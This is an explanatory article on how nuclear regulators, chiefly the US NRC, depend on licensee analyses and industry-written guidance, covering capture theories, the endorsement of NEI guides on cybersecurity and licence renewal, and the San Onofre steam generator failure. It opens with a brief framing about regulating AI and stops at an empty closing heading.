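# Nuclear regulators' reliance on licensee expertise and industry-written guidance, and its lessons for AI regulation

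## Nuclear regulators, the companies they license and what capture means

Nuclear regulators are government bodies that license and inspect nuclear power plants and set their safety rules. For much of this work they depend on the companies they license. The company that runs a plant (the licensee, or operator) holds most of the data about it and writes the analysis used to argue that it is safe. In the United States, the industry's trade association also writes guides on how to comply with the rules. Critics of this arrangement speak of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Defenders of the arrangement reply that nobody else knows the plants well enough to do the work. Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence now face a similar problem, because the companies that train the most capable AI models know far more about them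 than any public body does.

### Who does what

Congress created the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in 1974 by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. *The Nuclear Regulatory Process* (2007), one of the clearest short accounts of how the system works, comes from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI).

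By that account the licensee has primary responsibility for safety. A company that wants an operating licence submits a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, gives the limits on its operation and analyses the safety of its structures and equipment. The NRC staff then write their own safety evaluation, using the applicant's report as their main document. A licence may go through hundreds of amendments over the life of the plant. For each one the licensee describes the change and argues for it, and the staff can ask for more information before they decide. The NRC can refuse a licence or an amendment, fine a licensee, order a shutdown, or suspend or revoke a licence.

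Much of the argument concerns the plant's design basis, the set of events, such as a tsunami of a given height, that the plant must be able to withstand. In the NRC's rules, the term covers the functions each piece of equipment must perform and the specific values that bound its design. Suppose the design basis of a coastal plant includes a wave of six metres. The height of the sea wall and the position of the pumps and emergency generators all follow from that number. If the plant should have been designed for ten metres, it can comply with every rule and still flood. The licensee usually calculates the wave height, and that calculation determines much of the plant's flood protection.

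Once a plant is running, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects it by sampling. In 2007 the minimum inspection programme took about 2,000 hours per reactor per year, with at least two full-time resident inspectors at each site. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) estimated that an employee doing direct regulatory work spends 1,481 hours a year on it, so 2,000 hours is the work of about one and a third employees. Licensees also report performance indicators every quarter, using data they generate themselves. Inspectors check the accuracy of those reports, and plants with worse results get more inspection.

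The operators also act together through industry organizations. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) represents them in Washington and writes technical guides, which the NRC may endorse as an acceptable way to meet a rule. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund, studies components and methods of analysis and submits reports to the NRC for approval. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose teams, drawn partly from other plants, review each plant in turn. INPO does not publish its evaluations. Engineering societies also write codes and standards. NEI estimated that the NRC's rules and guidance named about 4,000 codes and standards, of which the rules made only about 20 compulsory.

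Before 2012, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) reviewed and inspected Japan's nuclear plants, but it was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), attached to the Cabinet Office, wrote safety guidelines and checked NISA's reviews. The utilities dealt with both through the Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC). At the time of the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, Japan still had the mixture of promotion and regulation that the US Congress had ended in 1974. A parliamentary inquiry called the outcome regulatory capture, and in 2012 a new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both bodies.

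### Why the licensee knows more

Two reactors of the same model stand on different sites with different water sources, and after thirty years of repairs and modifications their equipment differs too. The licensee has the drawings, maintenance records and test results for its plant, while the regulator has only what the licensee submits and what its inspectors happen to see. A US plant employs several hundred people, many of whom work only on that plant.

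Computer modelling of accidents widens the gap, because a model needs detailed inputs about the particular plant, and the company that built the reactor often owns the method and treats it as a trade secret. A regulator can check a licensee's calculation by running its own (a confirmatory analysis), and the NRC has a research programme partly for this purpose. But it would need something like a second engineering department for each plant to do this for every submission.

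The NRC can also demand written information from licensees under 10 CFR 50.54(f). If the staff only want to verify that a plant complies with its existing licensing terms, they can simply ask. For anything else, they must first set out reasons that justify the burden on the licensee. The staff can therefore ask whether a sea wall is as high as the licence requires more easily than they can ask whether that height is enough.

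### Who pays for the regulator

Companies that hold or want licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pay most of its budget. Federal law requires the agency to recover about 100 percent of its budget through fees, excluding certain activities such as export work and some of the groundwork for advanced reactors. For fiscal year 2026, the budget is $971.5 million and fees cover $818.8 million, or 84 percent. Of those fees, $630.6 million comes from annual charges on licensees and $188.2 million from charges for specific services such as licence reviews and inspections. The standard rate for these services is now $337 an hour, up from $318 the year before. The NRC says the rate rose mainly because it expected to have about 121 fewer staff on direct regulatory work, mostly after voluntary resignations, and so had to spread its costs over fewer hours.

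Relying on fees from the companies it regulates can make an agency more open to their influence. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) lists dependence on regulated firms for funds among the ordinary routes to capture, and gives the example of the Office of Thrift Supervision. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American banks had some choice of regulator, and the agency apparently courted fee-paying institutions by promising lax treatment. The NRC's position is better in one important respect, because Congress sets its budget, the fees are compulsory, and the owner of a commercial power reactor cannot choose another regulator. The pressure is more likely to come through Congress and the White House, since companies that pay by the hour have good reason to complain about long reviews. The 2026 fee rule, which carries out a presidential order, sets fixed caps on the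 fees for reviews that end in a safety evaluation.

### Theories of capture

Discussions of capture usually start with a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The benefits he had in mind were economic: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products, and fixed prices. Firms get these benefits because each has a lot at stake, while an ordinary voter has little reason to follow the matter. Part of his evidence was that, in the early 1930s, US states set tighter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks were taking the railways' business. Stigler was not writing about reactor safety, or any other kind of safety.

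Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that political scientists had described industry-dominated agencies since the 1950s. They also relay an objection to his truck figures, which is that states with long railway hauls may have had fewer people, and so less to fear from heavy trucks. Stigler also assumed, without showing it, that what suits an industry must hurt the public. That assumption is too strong for nuclear power, because a serious accident can destroy the owner's plant, so the owner wants to avoid one as well. The owner's and the public's interests still differ over how much to spend on protection against unlikely events, because the owner pays for a sea wall but does not bear all of the harm from a flood.

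*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture more strictly, as regulation repeatedly moving away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture must give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the move. Showing that the industry had a motive, or that it benefited, is not enough. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases.

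On this view, capture comes in degrees. It is weak if the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping the rules or starting again with a new agency. The kind that matters for nuclear safety is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced. They distinguish it from Stigler's kind, in which firms want more regulation to keep competitors out.

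Companies can capture a regulator by material means, such as bribes, industry jobs for former officials, and political pressure through legislators they support. Kwak adds cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's outlook. He argues that officials give more weight to the views of people they see as their own kind, see as having higher status, or know socially. His evidence comes largely from laboratory experiments in which people sorted into arbitrary groups trusted and rewarded fellow members more. Those experiments are quite different from a licensing review, and Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. The idea is at least plausible in nuclear regulation, because regulators and the companies they license both recruit from the small profession of nuclear engineering.

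Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described a third route, which she worked out from pollution rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency. The law obliges an agency to consider everything that anyone submits on a proposed rule, and nothing obliges the senders to be brief. Well-funded parties send in more and more technical material. Groups with less money can't keep up and drop out, and the overstretched staff are left with the industry's version. This works even on officials who are determined to resist, and it can happen without anyone planning it. (By Carpenter and Moss's definition the unplanned version would not count as capture, since nobody intended it.)

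### Dependence without capture

Wagner describes a problem of too much information. In nuclear regulation, the more common difficulty is that the regulator needs data, methods or skills that only the firms have. This technical dependence can exist without capture, though not every author separates the two. *Agency Hygiene* (Bagley, 2010) counts it among the ways in which an agency acting in good faith can slide into a "capture dynamic", because the agency may rely on firms for information and "lack the means or ability to review that information skeptically". The inability to review is the important condition, since every nuclear regulator relies on its licensees' information but some can review it.

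Bagley also shows how easily people can call an agency captured too soon. After a gas pipeline exploded in California in September 2010 and killed seven people, the federal pipeline regulator looked like a textbook case of capture. It may have been one, but it might equally have lacked legal powers or money, employed incompetent people, or left the work to state agencies that were themselves captured. It might even have been doing an adequate job in a country that tolerates occasional explosions because preventing all of them would cost too much. Bagley argues that one needs to know whether the agency would have done its duty more zealously without undue industry pressure, which is hard to find out.

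There is a strong case for relying on the industry even when the regulator doesn't have to. An operator that has to make its own safety argument has to understand its plant. If the regulator wrote the argument, the operator could treat safety as someone else's responsibility, and the regulator would end up reviewing its own work. People who run plants also know what a crew can realistically do on a night shift, and a shared guide lets dozens of plants learn from a fault at one of them. Congress took a similar view of technical standards in general when it passed a 1995 act telling federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, which work under rules on open procedure and balanced membership. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes the NRC as exempt from the act but following it by choice.

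The case against this reliance is just as serious. Whoever writes an analysis picks the scenarios, the model and the safety margin, and a reviewer mostly sees what the author put in. An unwelcome answer can mean a long shutdown or an expensive wall, so even honest engineers feel pressure to reach a favorable one. A mistake in a shared guide spreads to every plant that follows it. Trade association guides also aren't written by the balanced committees that consensus standards require, and few outsiders can afford the expertise to challenge them. Over time, regulatory staff who only review other people's calculations may lose the ability to do their own, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they found no errors because there were none or because they could no longer detect them.

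These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The first supports letting licensees do the writing, but it doesn't require a regulator that cannot check their work. When a regulator has accepted a licensee's data, analysis or guidance, the questions are whether it could check and refuse the material, and whether it did. Checking requires access to the data and staff who can do the calculation, while refusing requires legal power and enough political backing to use it. A regulator that could not check was dependent, whatever anyone's motives were. If it could check and refuse, had good grounds to refuse and accepted anyway, capture becomes a serious possibility, alongside the more ordinary explanations on Bagley's list. A record of acceptances is weak evidence by itself, because sound submissions should be accepted.

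## How the US regulator endorses guidance written by the industry

Many rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are short and general. Its cybersecurity rule, for example, requires a licensee to provide "high assurance" that its digital systems are adequately protected against cyber attacks. An engineer complying with the rule needs to know which of the plant's digital devices it covers and what to do to each one. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) often writes this guidance, and the NRC then decides whether to accept it.

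The NRC's Management Directive 6.6, *Regulatory Guides* (2022), directs staff to endorse industry guidance documents "as appropriate", along with consensus and international standards. The NRC usually does so in a regulatory guide, which describes one or more methods its staff will accept for meeting a rule.

### From NEI's draft to the NRC's endorsement

The industry can take part before anyone has drafted a guide. NEI's *Draft Regulatory Issue Resolution Protocol* (2014) covers plants that make and process reactor fuel, and NEI described it as essentially identical to protocols already in use in other NRC programmes. Managers from the NRC and the industry first agree on how to define the problem and what would count as solving it. The NRC then drafts the regulatory basis for a solution, and the industry can comment in writing before the NRC settles it. One possible result is an NEI guide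 that the NRC endorses. The NRC keeps all its powers and can decline to handle an issue this way. Outsiders have no comparable role, although the NRC's usual transparency policies apply.

NEI drafts the guide with engineers from its member companies, and the NRC staff comment on it, often line by line. In a table of NRC comments on NEI 16-16, a draft guide to failures in digital control systems, NEI agreed with some points and marked others as unresolved. After the NRC commented on an appendix to NEI 96-07, the industry's guide to changes a plant may make without approval, participants at a meeting decided to delete one worked example.

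NEI keeps control of the text during all this. When an NRC employee asked for a clean copy of another guide, Kline (2013), in *NEI 06-06*, replied for NEI with a version that contained the changes from the last public meeting. Anyone may attend these meetings, but it takes a good deal of expertise to influence a draft. At a 2019 meeting on NEI 17-06, the NRC staff told NEI that they had not yet decided how they would endorse the guide, if they endorsed it at all. A member of the public asked whether an abbreviation in the discussion had to do with General Electric. (It didn't.)

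Once NEI has a version to submit, it writes to the NRC to ask for endorsement. If the NRC plans to respond in a regulatory guide, its staff follow instruction TEC-004, *Regulatory Guide Review, Development, Revision, and Withdraw Process* (2023), which has 69 numbered steps and standard timetables of six, nine or eleven months. A technical lead drafts the guide and an analysis of why the agency needs it and what it would cost. Since May 2023, that analysis has needed figures only if the guide accompanies a new rule or would in effect add requirements or costs.

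Other NRC offices and the agency's lawyers review the draft, and the NRC then publishes it for public comment, typically for 30, 45 or 60 days. Public comment is one of the 69 steps in the process. Afterwards, the staff respond to the comments in writing, revise the guide and circulate it for further review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside experts, can review the guide before the public comment period, after it, or both.

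The NRC may endorse the industry's text in the final guide, in full or with exceptions, or decline to endorse it. Under Directive 6.6, the staff can endorse a text only if they have evaluated it and found it acceptable in whole or in part, and they must explain any limits. The endorsement must appear in the section of the guide that sets out the staff's own positions, not just in the list of references. It does not extend to other documents that the text cites.

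The NRC can also accept a guide by letter, as the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) noted in its account of the regulatory process. The 69 steps apply only to regulatory guides, so a letter can come much faster. The NRC sent its letter *Nuclear Energy Institute 13-10, “Cyber Security Control Assessments,” Revision 1* (2014) eight days after NEI's request, though Revision 1 had only added a template and some examples to an existing guide.

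### The legal effect of an endorsed guide

Regulatory guides, unlike rules, do not bind licensees. A licensee may use a different method from the one in a guide if it can show that the method satisfies the rule. NRC staff write "should" in guides and use "must" only when referring to a requirement.

In practice, using a method from a regulatory guide is much easier than using another method. According to Directive 6.6, it "relieves the applicant or licensee of the burden of demonstrating" that the method satisfies the rule. A licensee with its own method has to make that case to the staff, wait for the answer and, if the NRC charges for the review, pay by the hour. Few companies would choose this without a good reason. A guide also becomes binding on a plant if the licensee writes it into the plant's licensing basis, the set of requirements and commitments that the NRC holds that plant to.

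Endorsement also makes it harder for the NRC to change its position later. If the staff conclude that a method in a regulatory guide is no longer acceptable, withdrawing the guide could count as a backfit (a new requirement on an already licensed plant) for plants that use it. The NRC generally has to justify a backfit by a substantial gain in safety that is worth the cost, unless the plant is breaking an existing requirement or the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public. If withdrawal would be a backfit and the staff can't justify it, Directive 6.6 forbids them to withdraw the guide, although new applicants have to use something else. Licensees may also keep using older versions of a guide after the NRC has revised it. A mistake in an endorsed guide is therefore harder to remove than to introduce. Since 2022, the staff have had to review each guide only every ten years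 instead of every five.

The guide's wording therefore matters a great deal. Where a rule uses a general phrase and an endorsed guide gives a definition or a number, most plants will design their programmes around that definition or number. NRC staff may also refer to the guide in licensing, inspection and enforcement. Someone who wants to know what a rule requires at a real plant has to read the guide, and changing one word in it can change what dozens of plants do even if the rule stays the same.

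### Trade association guides and consensus standards

The NRC also relies on consensus standards from engineering societies such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose balanced committees are meant to keep any single group from dictating a standard.

An NEI guide is the industry's agreed position on how to comply with a rule. NEI describes itself as responsible for "establishing unified policy on behalf of its members", who include plant operators, reactor designers, engineering firms and fuel companies. The NRC may well improve a guide, but no rule requires NEI to include a state government, an independent scientist or a critic of nuclear power on its drafting team.

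US law on standards does not fill this gap. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 also requires federal agencies to take part in the bodies that write consensus standards when this serves the public interest, and to explain to the White House budget office why they haven't used such a standard when they don't. That office's Circular A-119 sets out the policy in detail. NEI considers the NRC exempt from the act, but Directive 6.6 makes the NRC's office directors responsible for complying with the circular.

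The act's instruction concerns consensus standards, and it neither requires nor forbids the NRC to use a trade association's guide. The NRC endorses NEI guides under its own policy, and the main safeguard against a one-sided guide is the quality of the staff's review.

### How many guides there are

The NRC's (2018) list of the standards that its documents cite has 43 entries for NEI, which cover 42 documents because one appears twice under slightly different numbers. Regulatory guides cite 29 of these documents, and most of the other 13 appear only in inspection documents. The list has no titles, but many of the subjects can be identified from the NRC guides that cite the documents. They include fire protection, leak tests of the containment building, emergency planning, worker fatigue, site security, groundwater contamination and the models that estimate the risk of an accident. The list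 also includes NEI 12-06, on emergency equipment after Fukushima. These counts exclude guides from NEI's predecessor, such as NUMARC 87-00 on station blackout.

The number of endorsements could be lower than 29, since citing a document is not the same as endorsing it. But the list also misses some endorsements, such as that of NEI 13-10, a cybersecurity guide the NRC had accepted by letter a year earlier.

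Some of these guides apply well beyond a single rule. NEI 97-04 sets out which functions and values belong to a plant's design basis. NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), also known as NEI 99-02, is the industry's own guide to the quarterly performance indicators that help determine how closely the NRC watches plants.

### Licence renewal and NEI 95-10

US reactors start with licences of up to 40 years. A company that wants to run a reactor for longer must apply for renewal and show how it will manage the ageing of the reactor's equipment. NEI 95-10 is the industry's guide to these applications. The NRC published drafts of its own guide in 1990, 1996 and 2000, and issued the final version in 2001.

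In January 2005 NEI published Revision 5 of NEI 95-10. The NRC's *Final Regulatory Guide* (2005) records that the staff prepared a new draft regulatory guide endorsing it with two exceptions. One was to part of an appendix on non-safety equipment that is directly connected to safety equipment, such as an ordinary pipe joined to a safety system. The other was to a paragraph headed "Exposure Duration". The notice doesn't give the staff's reasons for rejecting these passages. The first subject matters because a failure in an ordinary pipe can damage the safety system next to it, and because each such pipe included in the review adds to the licensee's work.

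The NRC asked for comments on 2 February, held a public workshop on 2 March and closed the comment period on 31 March. It received no comments, but NEI responded in June by issuing Revision 6, which accepted the staff's position on both points. The NRC endorsed that revision without exceptions in September.

The NRC fully endorsed the industry's document after its staff objected to two passages and got both changed. The final guide doesn't show those objections, so the number of full endorsements is a poor measure of how carefully the NRC reads. The lack of comments during the comment period is more worrying, since it left the NRC's own staff as the only check on the guide. Wagner described a different pattern in pollution regulation, where industry overwhelms the agency with submissions. Here the industry had no need to send comments, because it could rewrite the document itself.

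NEI has since written another guide, NEI 17-01, for plants seeking a second renewal. Hanson submitted it to the NRC in March 2017 (*Endorsement of NEI 17-01*).

### Cybersecurity and NEI 13-10

The dispute over NEI 13-10 is better documented. Under the cybersecurity rule, each licensee identifies its critical digital assets, the devices that need protection. By NEI's account, the industry had expected only small handfuls of devices to need an assessment, but plants identified hundreds or even thousands. NEI 13-10 sorts them into groups so that only "direct" assets have to go through the full set of security controls. Three other groups need only a shorter list of baseline protections: "indirect" assets, assets used only for emergency preparedness, and assets in the balance of plant, roughly the part that turns steam into electricity.

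NEI's *Cyber Security Control Assessments* (2017), Revision 5 of the guide, lists a core team of 21 people, 20 from companies that operate plants and one from NEI. Their stated aim was to "minimize the burden on licensees" while still meeting the rule's standard of protection. NEI revised the section on sorting assets after a 2016 workshop that NRC observers attended, and described the new version as clearer.

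On 10 February 2017, NEI asked the NRC to endorse the guide. On 21 July the staff replied, in the NRC's *Nuclear Energy Institute 13-10, “Cyber Security Control Assessments,” Revision 5* (2017), that they could not find the guide acceptable until NEI fixed three things. These were a set of questions and answers, the references to a flow chart, and a term that had changed from "safety" functions in Revision 4 to "safety-related" functions in Revision 5.

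The two terms sound alike, but "safety-related" has a narrow technical meaning in nuclear regulation. The staff pointed out that plants also rely on equipment outside that category during and after some events, including events not analysed in the main accident chapter of the plant's safety report. Suppose operators would use a pump that is not safety-related to cool the reactor in one of those events. The pump's digital controller would be a direct asset under Revision 4, but Revision 5 would have let a licensee put it in a lower group and protect it less, even though an attack on it could affect safety.

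The NRC told NEI to restore the old term and add a definition. Equipment would count as performing a safety function, whether or not it was formally "safety-related", if the plant relied on it under any conditions to keep the reactor's cooling system intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or limit accidents that could expose people off the site to radiation. The staff enclosed a copy of the guide marked up with the changes. Revision 6 was dated 31 August, according to the NRC (2017), and the NRC accepted it on 7 September, seven weeks after its objection. Given the conditions in the July letter, NEI presumably used the staff's wording or something close to it.

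The staff refused the wording on a point of substance, and the refusal worked. NEI may not have been trying to weaken the rule, since an engineer could easily have picked the more familiar term without thinking through the result, but the effect on the plants would have been the same. The staff could compare the new text with a version they had already accepted, which won't always be possible. A gap that had been there since the first edition would have been harder to spot.

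NEI later asked for further changes. The rule covers balance-of-plant equipment that could directly or indirectly affect reactivity (the rate of the nuclear reaction) and could cause an unplanned shutdown or a sudden change in the plant's output. Gross (2020), in *Endorsement of NEI White Paper*, reported that licensees interpreted "affecting reactivity" differently. Some counted only events that changed the reactor's thermal power by more than 20 percent, while others counted any uncontrolled change. NEI proposed to count only equipment whose failure would cut the plant's electrical output to zero within 15 minutes, in line with the standards for non-nuclear power stations. Gross wrote that licensees with a cautious reading could then cover fewer devices. He also asked the NRC to supply its own wording and technical data for any revision it wanted.

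There is a fair case for this change, since a security team that has to look after a thousand unimportant devices has less time for the important ones. But the cautious plants gained the most room to do less, and the text of the rule stayed the same. The NRC accepted this paper and three others, on safety, security and emergency preparedness. NEI then put all four into Revision 7, which the NRC accepted in its entirety (Sampson, 2022, *NRC Review of NEI 13-10, “Cyber Security Control Assessments,” Revision 7*).

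Sampson added in the letter that the staff's acceptance of the trade association's voluntary guide was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send their rules to Congress before they take effect. He also wrote that the staff planned to note their acceptance in the NRC's own cybersecurity guide. The NRC published the revised version in February 2023, and Utility Dive reported that it included references to industry guidance on identifying critical digital assets.

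### Arguments over the practice

The NRC uses regulatory guides mainly because they save staff time and simplify licensing, and an industry draft saves even more time. The staff can settle a method once instead of reviewing a different one from every plant. In its 2014 protocol, NEI added that the NRC may want industry guidance to get a consistent approach. The industry can also go further than a regulatory guide, because the chief nuclear officers of all the utilities can agree to a formal initiative that commits every plant. This may bring quick improvements that the NRC would otherwise have to justify as backfits. The weakness is that the initiative is a promise within the industry, not a commitment to the NRC, although the NRC can inspect and enforce the parts that fall under its rules.

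The main objection, that whoever writes a document also frames the problem, applies to NEI 13-10. NEI began work on it because plants had too many devices to assess, and looked for ways to streamline the process. A regulator starting from the same rule might have first asked which attacks would do the most harm. The corrections the staff demanded in 2017 did not change NEI's starting point.

The NRC can also judge industry guidance against earlier industry guidance. The NRC's *Documents Supporting the Review of Nuclear Energy Institute 13-10* include NEI 08-09, an earlier NEI guide to cybersecurity plans. This is reasonable, since the NRC had already accepted NEI 08-09 and the two guides have to be consistent, but any mistake in the first guide then becomes part of the standard for judging the second.

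Outsiders face further obstacles to checking the guidance. When NRC staff asked NEI to cite already endorsed measures in NEI 16-16, NEI replied that it did not intend to cite the digital designs the staff had approved, because much of the material was proprietary. The staff could look up those designs in their own files, but a university engineer checking the guide could not.

Even if the NRC reviews guidance soundly, plants may still apply it badly. Licensees used NEI 01-01, an endorsed guide to digital upgrades, to decide whether they could modify equipment without a licence amendment. NRC inspectors found inconsistencies in the licensees' engineering evaluations and in how they had documented them. The NRC had to clarify its endorsement and add guidance on how to show that a digital modification was unlikely to fail.

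## San Onofre and the industry guide to changes made without approval

Licensees that used NEI 01-01 for digital upgrades were applying 10 CFR 50.59, the rule under which a plant's owner decides whether a change needs the NRC's approval. NEI 96-07 is the industry's general guide to this rule. The rule and the guide came under scrutiny after January 2012, when a nearly new steam generator leaked at the San Onofre plant in California. The owner had installed it without asking the NRC to approve the design.

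### How the rule works

The licensee first screens the work by asking whether it would affect a function described in the plant's final safety analysis report, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. If not, this rule requires no further evaluation.

If the answer is yes, the licensee compares the change with eight criteria. According to the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal rules), it must first get a licence amendment if the change would do any of these things:

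1. make an accident analysed in the safety report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse;
4. do the same for the consequences of an equipment malfunction;
5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover;
6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover;
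7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from a method of analysis that the report describes.

A change to the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence, always needs an amendment.

If the licensee applies for an amendment, the NRC announces the application, members of the public can request a hearing, and the staff review the change before it goes ahead. Otherwise, the licensee keeps a written evaluation on file and sends the NRC a brief summary at least every two years. Inspectors look at a sample of the evaluations.

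The NRC introduced the words "more than a minimal increase" in a revision of the rule (NRC 1999). Under the older wording, even a very small increase could require approval. The industry complained that licensees were filing amendment requests for changes that hardly affected the plant and dropping some useful changes to avoid the paperwork.

### What NEI 96-07 adds

The rule gives no number for "minimal". NEI issued Revision 1 of its guide in November 2000, and the NRC endorsed it that month in Regulatory Guide 1.187, *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments*.

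Under NEI 96-07, engineers usually judge an increase in accident frequency qualitatively. If they have calculated it, an increase of up to 10 percent counts as minimal. The likelihood of a component malfunctioning can as much as double. The calculated radiation dose may rise by up to a tenth of the gap between its current value and the regulatory limit. If the limit is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the calculated dose is 5, the gap is 20, so the dose could rise by 2 rem, to 7, without approval, provided that it also stays within the NRC's guideline for that type of accident.

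The eighth criterion concerns the "method of evaluation", which in the guide means the whole framework of a calculation, including its computer programs and built-in assumptions. A new method can make a plant look safer even though nothing in the plant has changed. The rule therefore lets a licensee change an element of a method only if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious. The licensee may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended use.

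NRC inspectors also use NEI 96-07 to check licensees' evaluations. According to the NRC's 2018 list of cited standards, six inspection documents cite it, some of them about inspectors' training. If the guide contains a mistake, the licensee and the inspector may both repeat it.

### The new steam generators

A steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through them and boils the clean water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water can escape by a route that bypasses the containment building.

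Southern California Edison, which ran San Onofre, installed new steam generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Unit 2 in January 2010 and in Unit 3 a year later. The new generators differed from the old ones, though press reports called them "like-for-like" replacements, the industry's term for identical ones. Edison treated them as different and carried out the screening and the evaluation. It concluded that it needed amendments only for the limits on tube inspection and repair and for a change in the peak containment pressure after an accident. NRC inspectors reviewed the Unit 2 evaluation in 2009 and raised no objection.

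On 31 January 2012 a tube in Unit 3 began to leak, and Edison shut the reactor down. Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public from the release at 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit, according to the NRC's own review, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). The greater concern was that more than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn against their neighbours after the equivalent of about one year at full power. Edison later found two tubes with similar wear in Unit 2.

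The cause was a form of vibration called fluid-elastic instability. When steam and water flow past a tube fast enough, the tube takes energy from the flow and its vibration grows. Designers put bars between the curved tops of the tubes to stop them moving sideways, out of the plane of the curve. At San Onofre the tubes moved within that plane, and the bars did not grip them tightly enough to prevent it. Mitsubishi's computer model had also miscalculated the flow around the tubes, so the generators had much less safety margin than the designers believed.

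The NRC (2013) reported that Edison's engineers questioned the results and suitability of that model, FIT-III, "on numerous occasions" during the design, but in the end accepted what Mitsubishi proposed. Mitsubishi also did not rigorously follow up all the concerns its outside consultants raised. The companies had the technical knowledge to question the design, and the regulator was not part of the discussion.

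Edison asked to restart Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power for up to 150 days. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the NRC's process for deciding on a restart amounted to a licence amendment, which would entitle the public to a hearing. An NRC licensing board agreed in May 2013. Edison announced on 7 June that it would close both units permanently, and the Commission later vacated the board's decision because the closure had made it moot. The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the design, and rated the violation at Unit 3 as having low to moderate safety significance.

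### The inspector general's inquiry

The NRC has an inspector general who investigates the agency. After complaints from Congress and public interest groups, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined how the agency had overseen Edison's use of the rule. Investigators also asked NRC officials whether Edison had needed a license amendment and whether a review would have found the problem.

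The investigators found that Edison had changed at least 14 methods of analysis listed in its safety report without mentioning them in the screening, so it had never asked whether the eighth criterion applied to them. They called the 2009 inspection a missed opportunity to notice such weaknesses. The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight* quotes their conclusion that there was "no assurance that NRC reached the correct conclusion" in that inspection. The inspector who reviewed Edison's evaluation was on roughly his second inspection of this kind, and his team leader told the investigators there was no specific training for it.

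Two further findings were that project managers at NRC headquarters had not always reviewed Edison's updates to its safety report on time, and that the special inspection team that the NRC sent in 2012, after the leak, had not recorded a conclusion on whether Edison should have applied for an amendment.

Dapas and colleagues replied for the NRC in March 2015 that the 2012 team and later inspections had found Edison's decision consistent with the rule. They confirmed one violation, which the NRC classed as minor. Edison had switched structural analysis programs, from ANSYS to ABAQUS, and had treated this as a change to an element of a method. The NRC considered it a switch to a different method, so Edison should have shown that the agency had approved ABAQUS for that use. Still, inspectors saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would have needed approval.

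On the 2009 inspection, the NRC replied that inspectors only ever take samples. It promised more training, clearer instructions for project managers and two notices to licensees, but no general increase in inspection hours. It left the rule unchanged and called the inspector general's findings "tangential to the technical cause". Dapas headed the regional office that had carried out the inspection, although he took over only after the leak. His position is a reason to read the reply with some care, but the engineering evidence mostly supports it.

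### Would an amendment review have caught the error?

Utility Dive reported that a former senior NRC official told the inspector general the agency could have discovered the basic flaw if it had required a license amendment. His view has some merit. Reviewers can send a licensee written questions, and one about the flow calculations might have revealed the doubts of Edison's own engineers. The NRC's later comparison with other plants, which used limited data, also suggested that flow conditions at San Onofre were outside the range of successful experience. A reviewer in 2009 could have tried the same comparison.

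But the reviewer would have needed a reason to try it. Nobody had recorded this kind of in-plane vibration in a working steam generator. Designers in the United States, Japan and other countries assumed that measures against sideways movement would prevent it. The NRC's review plan was vague about tube vibration, and the staff had no detailed guidance for checking calculations of the flow outside the tubes. Edison's safety report would not have helped much, because it gave little detail and steam generator makers treat their design criteria as proprietary. If Edison had applied only because of ABAQUS, the staff might have confined their review to that program.

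A review that followed the NRC's guidance at the time would therefore probably have missed the flaw, though it would have been more likely than a sampling inspection to find it. The NRC would most likely have needed a confirmatory analysis of the flow, or an unusually curious reviewer, to find the flaw.

In response, the NRC staff planned guidance for reviewing steam generators in two stages. A reviewer would first check whether a steam generator resembled designs with a good record, and would examine the calculations in detail only if it didn't. Inspectors could use the first stage even when the licensee did not need an amendment. This would be a sensible use of scarce expertise, since staff would focus on what is new about a design instead of whether the owner has filed an application.

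### Faults in the guide and faults in its use

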